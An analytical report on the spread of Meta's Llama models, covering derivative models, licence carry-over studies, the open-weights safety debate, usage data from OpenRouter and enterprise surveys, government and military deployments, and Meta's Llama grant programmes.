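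The Chinese company 01.AI did the same with its Yi models in November 2023, but renamed some components. After developers complained that this hid the resemblance and broke compatibility, the company agreed to restore Llama's names. This is clear evidence of copying, but Meta had largely assembled the design from other people's work. Meta's 2023 paper credits three of LLaMA's main features to the earlier models GPT-3, Google's PaLM and GPT-Neo. A later model with the same features may have taken them from Llama or from any of these, so a shared label alone is not enough to tell which.

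Meta's influence is clearer in the replications of 2023. LLaMA's first licence ruled out commercial use, so other groups set out to rebuild the model without Meta's weights. In April, the company Together and its partners published RedPajama, a dataset of about 1.2 trillion tokens that followed the recipe in Meta's paper. Researchers at Berkeley then trained OpenLLaMA on that data and released it under the Apache licence. These projects imitated Llama openly, even in their names. Their main purpose largely disappeared in July, when Meta allowed commercial use of Llama 2.

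Rivals' licences are the weakest evidence of Llama's influence. By March 2025, Qwen's QwQ-32B and Mistral 7B had Apache licences, while DeepSeek-R1 and Microsoft's Phi-4 had the equally permissive MIT licence. But developers had released language models under Apache terms before Llama existed, including GPT-NeoX in 2022, and each company had its own reasons to seek users, so Llama may not have been why these rivals chose permissive licences.

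Some rivals at first adopted licence terms similar to Meta's. Google's Gemma licence, like Meta's, makes developers pass on its terms and restricts what people may do with the model. Alibaba's early Qwen licence required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to get permission, a stricter version of Meta's clause. Alibaba later dropped this requirement for most model sizes. Competition with Llama may have contributed, but no published evidence separates its effect from that of competition with Mistral and DeepSeek.

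### What happens to Meta's terms

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, examined how often licence terms such as Meta's carry over when developers publish derivatives. Using the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, they compared licence labels in 320,065 pairs of a parent model and its derivative. The label changed in 14.98% of pairs.

Most licence changes went in one direction. Laufer and colleagues ranked licences in the order that best fitted these changes, from those that models tended to lose first to those they tended to gain last. The licences for Llama 2, 3, 3.1 and 3.2 all came before MIT and Apache, meaning that changes between one of these Llama licences and a permissive one were usually towards the permissive one. The Llama 3.3 licence came after MIT but before Apache. The order accounted for 84% of the changes. Laufer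 and colleagues conclude that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. This fits the rarity of enforcement, although carelessness would produce much the same pattern.

A new label may indicate a breach but does not prove one, because a developer may mark a Llama derivative "Apache" to describe their own changes and still include Meta's licence among the files. A developer can also keep the right label and ignore Meta's naming rule. The 15% figure covers every licence on the site, and Laufer and colleagues give no separate rate for Llama. They could study only models with a declared parent, and the makers of those models are probably more careful than average.

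The licensing of Llama derivatives can be muddled. DeepSeek labelled its distilled Llama models as MIT-licensed, although its documentation acknowledges the Llama licences of the originals. It also put its own name first, as in "DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B". Unless Meta had agreed to other terms, this breaks the rule that "Llama" must come first. Nvidia, which had much more to lose from a dispute with Meta, followed the rule.

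Developers keep the licence terms less often when they build a model into an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced popular models into about 136,000 code repositories and found that 35.5% of the steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. Only 0.4% of applications kept a licence of the same type when the model's licence was written specifically for machine learning, as Llama's is. A later study, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), put the figure at 4.2%.

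Both figures probably overstate the number of breaches. An application's licence normally covers its code, so a programmer can release code that calls Llama under MIT terms without claiming to relicense Llama. The licence label doesn't show whether the programmer also passed on Meta's terms. The 2026 study is also a poor guide to Llama in particular, because it covers only models with declared training datasets, and Meta declares none for its official Llama models on Hugging Face. It is safer to conclude that people who find an application on GitHub will rarely learn from its licence label that Meta restricts how they may use the underlying model.

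### The argument over modified weights

Some derivatives remove Meta's safety training, and nobody can recall weights once others have copied them. Meta countered in its 2023 account of the Llama ecosystem that AI is "safer and better aligned" when it is open to everyone. On this view, outside researchers who have the weights can find faults the developer missed, test fixes and share them. They can also study how safety training works inside the model, which a company that only sells access rarely allows.

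Other defenders of open weights argue from marginal risk. They say a modified Llama is dangerous only to the extent that it adds to what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and other models. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took that approach in July 2024. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights and advised the government to keep monitoring the risks.

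The marginal-risk argument was persuasive for Llama, which was less capable than later models, but it has to be made again for each more capable release. The argument from outside scrutiny is weakened because, even if researchers find a fault and Meta fixes it in a new version, anyone who has the old version can keep it.

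## Who used Llama, and for what

The companies that host Llama rarely publish its token volume, but Meta has published growth rates. In August 2024 Meta reported that token volume at its main cloud partners had more than doubled from May to July, and that monthly volume at some of the largest had grown tenfold since January. In December it reported that volume at key partners had grown by more than 50% in September alone. These rates are consistent, since tenfold growth over six months averages about 47% a month. But Meta gave no absolute figures, so the volume could still have been small after growing tenfold.

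The only absolute token figure in the August announcement came from Groq, a chip company that also hosts open models. Its chief executive, Jonathan Ross, said Groq was providing more than 400,000 developers with 5 billion free tokens a day on Llama. That averages about 12,500 tokens, or 9,000 words, per developer per day, though many had presumably signed up and never returned.

### Llama's fall on OpenRouter

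OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to hundreds of open and closed models and records the tokens. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) used these records to total each developer's tokens from November 2024 to November 2025. Llama came third among open-weight families with 3.96 trillion, behind DeepSeek with 14.37 trillion and Qwen with 5.59 trillion. Llama averaged about 10 billion tokens a day, only twice what Groq said it was giving away daily in August 2024.

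Most of Llama's use on OpenRouter probably came early in that period. According to Lambert and Brand, Meta's share of open-model tokens peaked at 37.4% in January 2025 and had fallen to zero by August. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1%, the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2%, and Meta's share was still zero.

OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand figures for only the ten most-used open models each month, so Meta's share is zero whenever no single Llama model makes the list, even though Llama could still have been in use. This cutoff favours DeepSeek over Meta, because DeepSeek's users concentrated on two models while Meta's had many sizes and versions to choose from. Aubakirova and colleagues name a Llama 2 coding model among those that gained programming traffic in late 2025, though a surge in such an old model would be surprising. Llama's decline was still real, because the same cutoff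 applied in January, when Llama had more than a third of the tokens.

OpenRouter's totals probably also leave out Llama derivatives from other developers. Aubakirova and colleagues list the German company TNG separately, with 1.13 trillion tokens, although its best-known models are merges of DeepSeek models. A popular Llama fine-tune would likewise count towards its developer's total rather than Meta's.

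OpenRouter's customers can switch models by changing a line of code, so they are likely to abandon an ageing model sooner than a bank that has spent months testing it. OpenRouter's data also exclude models that people run on their own machines. Aubakirova and colleagues note this about small models in particular, and Llama's most downloaded models were small.

The study also found that more than half of the tokens used with open models went on roleplay, which includes interactive stories and conversations with fictional characters, and 15–20% on programming. It suggests that open models attract roleplayers because they often have looser content filters. The categories come from automatic labelling of about 0.25% of prompts, from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. The labelling began in May 2025, when Llama's share of use was already falling, so the figures may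 not reflect how people used Llama.

### What companies told surveyors

Several surveys of which models companies use come from investors in AI companies. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at large companies and startups in summer 2025. It estimated that open models had 13% of their production use, down from 19% six months earlier, and that Llama had 9%, or about two-thirds of the open-model share. Menlo has invested in OpenRouter and in Anthropic, which led the survey with 32%.

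In November, Menlo commissioned a larger survey of 495 American decision-makers. In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) report that Llama was still the most widely adopted open-weight model in large companies. They put the share of all open models at 11% and attribute the decline in that share partly to Meta's lack of a major release since Llama 4. Chinese models had only 1% of the total, so the companies leaving Llama had mostly not switched to Qwen or DeepSeek.

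Menlo's summer percentage estimates shares of work done, while its November percentage approximates shares of money spent. A measure based on spending is likely to understate Llama's use, because a company that runs Llama on its own servers pays no model developer, and Menlo's market totals exclude what companies pay cloud hosts such as Amazon to run models.

The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers in spring 2025. Its report, *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic dominated, and that Meta and Mistral were popular among the open options. Larger companies used open models more, typically to keep data on their own premises or to fine-tune a model for a particular job.

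Those reasons had weakened by the time of the firm's next survey of 100 large companies. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, found that over a third now preferred closed models, and that data security had become one of the reasons for this preference. Large companies had also moved from fine-tuning models to writing better prompts, which removes much of the advantage of having the weights.

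McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI* describes a survey of more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries, which the consultancy ran with the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. According to The Innovator, the survey found that the most common open AI tools in companies in January 2025 came from large technology firms, such as Meta with Llama and Google with Gemma. Mozilla promotes open source, while Menlo and Andreessen Horowitz profit if closed models do well, yet their surveys all place Llama at or near the top among companies that used open models in 2025.

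In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), 12.5% of the 16,474 people who answered the question on language models wanted to use Llama in the following year, compared with 51.2% for OpenAI's GPT models, 17.1% for DeepSeek's reasoning models and 4.3% for Qwen. Of those who had used Llama, 48.3% wanted to continue, compared with 53.8% for Qwen and 67.5% for Claude Sonnet. Stack Overflow sells its archive of programming questions to AI developers, including OpenAI and Google, but has no obvious reason to favour or disfavour Llama.

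Mozilla's 2026 survey shows that open models had become common, at least for experiments, but it has no published share for Llama. SlashData, which ran the survey, reports that 79% of developers adding AI to their applications used open models and that 51% of those had them in production. So about 40% of all the developers surveyed had open models in production, compared with about 45% for closed models.

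### Companies with a result to show

Meta was the largest known user of Llama. In December 2024 it said that Meta AI, the assistant it had built with Llama, had nearly 600 million monthly users, far more than any outside company has reported reaching with Llama. Meta had put the assistant inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, so that number includes people who tried it once in a month while doing something else.

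The most quoted result comes from Meta's August 2024 announcement, which said that "Llama and GenAI" had brought a nearly 33% improvement in search-related responses in AT&T's customer care. Given that wording, other models may also have contributed, and Meta does not explain what AT&T measured or what it compared the result with. The announcement quotes executives from four of Meta's partners but nobody from AT&T, so the only support for the figure is Meta's own statement.

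The Shopify case is better supported. Meta reported that Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, was making 40 to 60 million inferences a day with fine-tuned versions of LLaVA, the Llama-based image model. An inference is one run of a model on one input, here usually a product listing. Shopify's engineers gave a similar figure in 2025, about 40 million calls and 16 billion tokens a day. That is more tokens than OpenRouter handled for all of Meta's models, and no public token count would have included them.

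By then, however, Shopify had replaced LLaVA with Llama 3.2 and later with a Qwen model. The engineers' figure confirms the scale of the work, but not that Shopify was still using Llama for it. A company that has built its system around open weights can change models without its customers noticing, which made Llama easy to adopt and to drop.

Spotify and LinkedIn have also described their own work with Llama. Spotify's researchers used it to write short explanations of why a listener might like a recommended song or podcast. In some tests, listeners were up to four times as likely to click on a recommendation with an explanation as on one without, though another model's explanations might have done as well. LinkedIn's engineers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B for tasks such as matching candidates to jobs, and calculated that it was 75 times as cost-effective as GPT-4 and 6 times as cost-effective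 as GPT-4o.

Many of Meta's other examples are forecasts or have no numbers. Accenture expected Llama 3.1 to raise productivity by 70% in writing its annual report on environmental and social matters. DoorDash used Llama to review code and answer engineers' questions, Goldman Sachs used it to extract information from documents, and the games company Niantic used it to decide how virtual pets react. Zoom's meeting assistant used Llama alongside Zoom's own models and closed ones. The list is good evidence that large companies found uses for Llama, mostly in routine work with text, but it doesn't show how much any of them relied on it.

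### Governments and armed forces

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had used a 13B Llama model to build a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Their June 2024 paper described it as a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. They had fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 military dialogues, a small amount for the purpose, and did not say whether the army had put the chatbot into service. Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy.

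The paper is weak evidence that Llama gave China's army something it would otherwise have lacked, because by mid-2024 Alibaba and other Chinese companies had released models at least as good as the one the researchers used.

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced an exception to its ban on military use of Llama. It said it was making the models available to US agencies working on defence and national security, and to their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Meta could hardly have arranged so many partnerships over a weekend, although the timing made the announcement look like a reply to Reuters. Meta later extended the exception to several American allies.

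Oracle, one of the partners, was already using Llama to summarise maintenance documents so that technicians could repair aircraft faster. Scale AI, another partner, had fine-tuned Llama 3 into Defense Llama, a model for planning operations and studying adversaries' weaknesses. An advertisement showed the model advising on which bombs to use against a building, and weapons experts told The Intercept that the advice was worthless. These examples don't show how widely military staff used Llama.

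Civilian agencies offer clearer examples of Llama in use. In March 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, gave about 1,500 staff a chatbot with a choice of two Claude models and Llama 3.2. In May, Wired reported that staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, had used Llama 2 to sort federal workers' replies to an email inviting them to resign. They apparently ran the model locally.

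The GSA added Llama to its government-wide purchasing programme in September 2025. Other AI companies had agreed to sell their products to agencies at a nominal price, but Llama was already free. The GSA checked that Llama's terms met federal requirements so that each agency did not have to. This made Llama easier for agencies to adopt but did not commit them to using it.

Meta's main examples from outside the United States were at an earlier stage. In December 2024 it said that India's skills ministry was "building on Llama" to support students, and that Argentina's government had announced plans for a WhatsApp chatbot to improve public services. The Indian ministry has reportedly since launched its assistant, which helps people find courses and jobs. Meta also mentioned local governments that used Llama through IBM, without naming them or saying what they did with it.

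### The grants

Meta also paid organisations to use Llama. It opened the first call for grant applications between 1 and 11 October 2023. Meta's *Call for Applications* (2024) dates the start of the grants to that month, and TechCabal (2023) described them as open to applicants on 11 October. Meta's *Unlocking economic impact through open source AI* instead gives September 2024, which is when the company announced the first winners. Meta's *Llama Impact Grants FAQ* (2023) set a deadline of 15 November and limited the money to non-profit organisations, universities and research institutions.

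More than 800 organisations from over 90 countries applied. Meta's *How Our Llama Grant Recipients Are Tackling Global Issues* (2024) names three winners of $500,000 each:

- Wadhwani AI, for a tool that helps Indian schoolchildren practise reading English
- Digital Green, for a chatbot that advises small farmers in India, Kenya and Nigeria
- Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, for software that matches patients to clinical trials

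Jacaranda Health, which runs a text-message service for new and expectant mothers in Africa, received $300,000 as runner-up.

For the second round, Meta offered up to $2 million and opened applications to companies. Meta's *Fostering Innovation and Economic Opportunity* lists ten recipients, announced in April 2025, who shared over $1.5 million. They included a British company building a robotic pharmacy, an Italian laboratory searching for antibiotics and a Mexican hurricane-warning app. FoondaMate, a study assistant on WhatsApp and Messenger, had the most users of the ten. Meta says four million students in Africa used it, but does not say how many of their questions it answered with Llama.

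The smaller Llama Impact Innovation Awards went to organisations in Africa, the Middle East, Turkey, Asia and Latin America. Each winner received up to $35,000 and a matching amount of advertising credit. Meta announced eleven winners, though its later page lists ten. Winners had to be using Llama already, so the awards are better evidence of how it was used than the first Impact Grants are. In Peru, for example, Hiperderecho used Llama to classify and index 60,000 Constitutional Court judgments and summarise them in both legal and everyday language. In Tanzania, teachers could ask a WhatsApp chatbot called Twiga to write exercises that fitted the national curriculum.

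Results from the first Impact Grants are harder to find. Digital Green received one to adapt Llama for its farmers' chatbot. A 2024 paper by the chatbot's developers reported over 15,000 farmers and 300,000 questions, but that version ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The figures show that farmers wanted the service, but they don't show whether Llama could provide it. In mid-2025, Meta's page on the grants still described the Llama version as planned.

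In 2023, before it won a grant, Jacaranda trained the 7B Llama 2 further on about 320 million tokens of Swahili and released the result as UlizaLlama, so that its service could answer mothers in their own language. According to Meta's page, the later grant was meant to expand the service across sub-Saharan Africa. The page does not report how many questions Llama has answered or whether the answers led more women to seek care.
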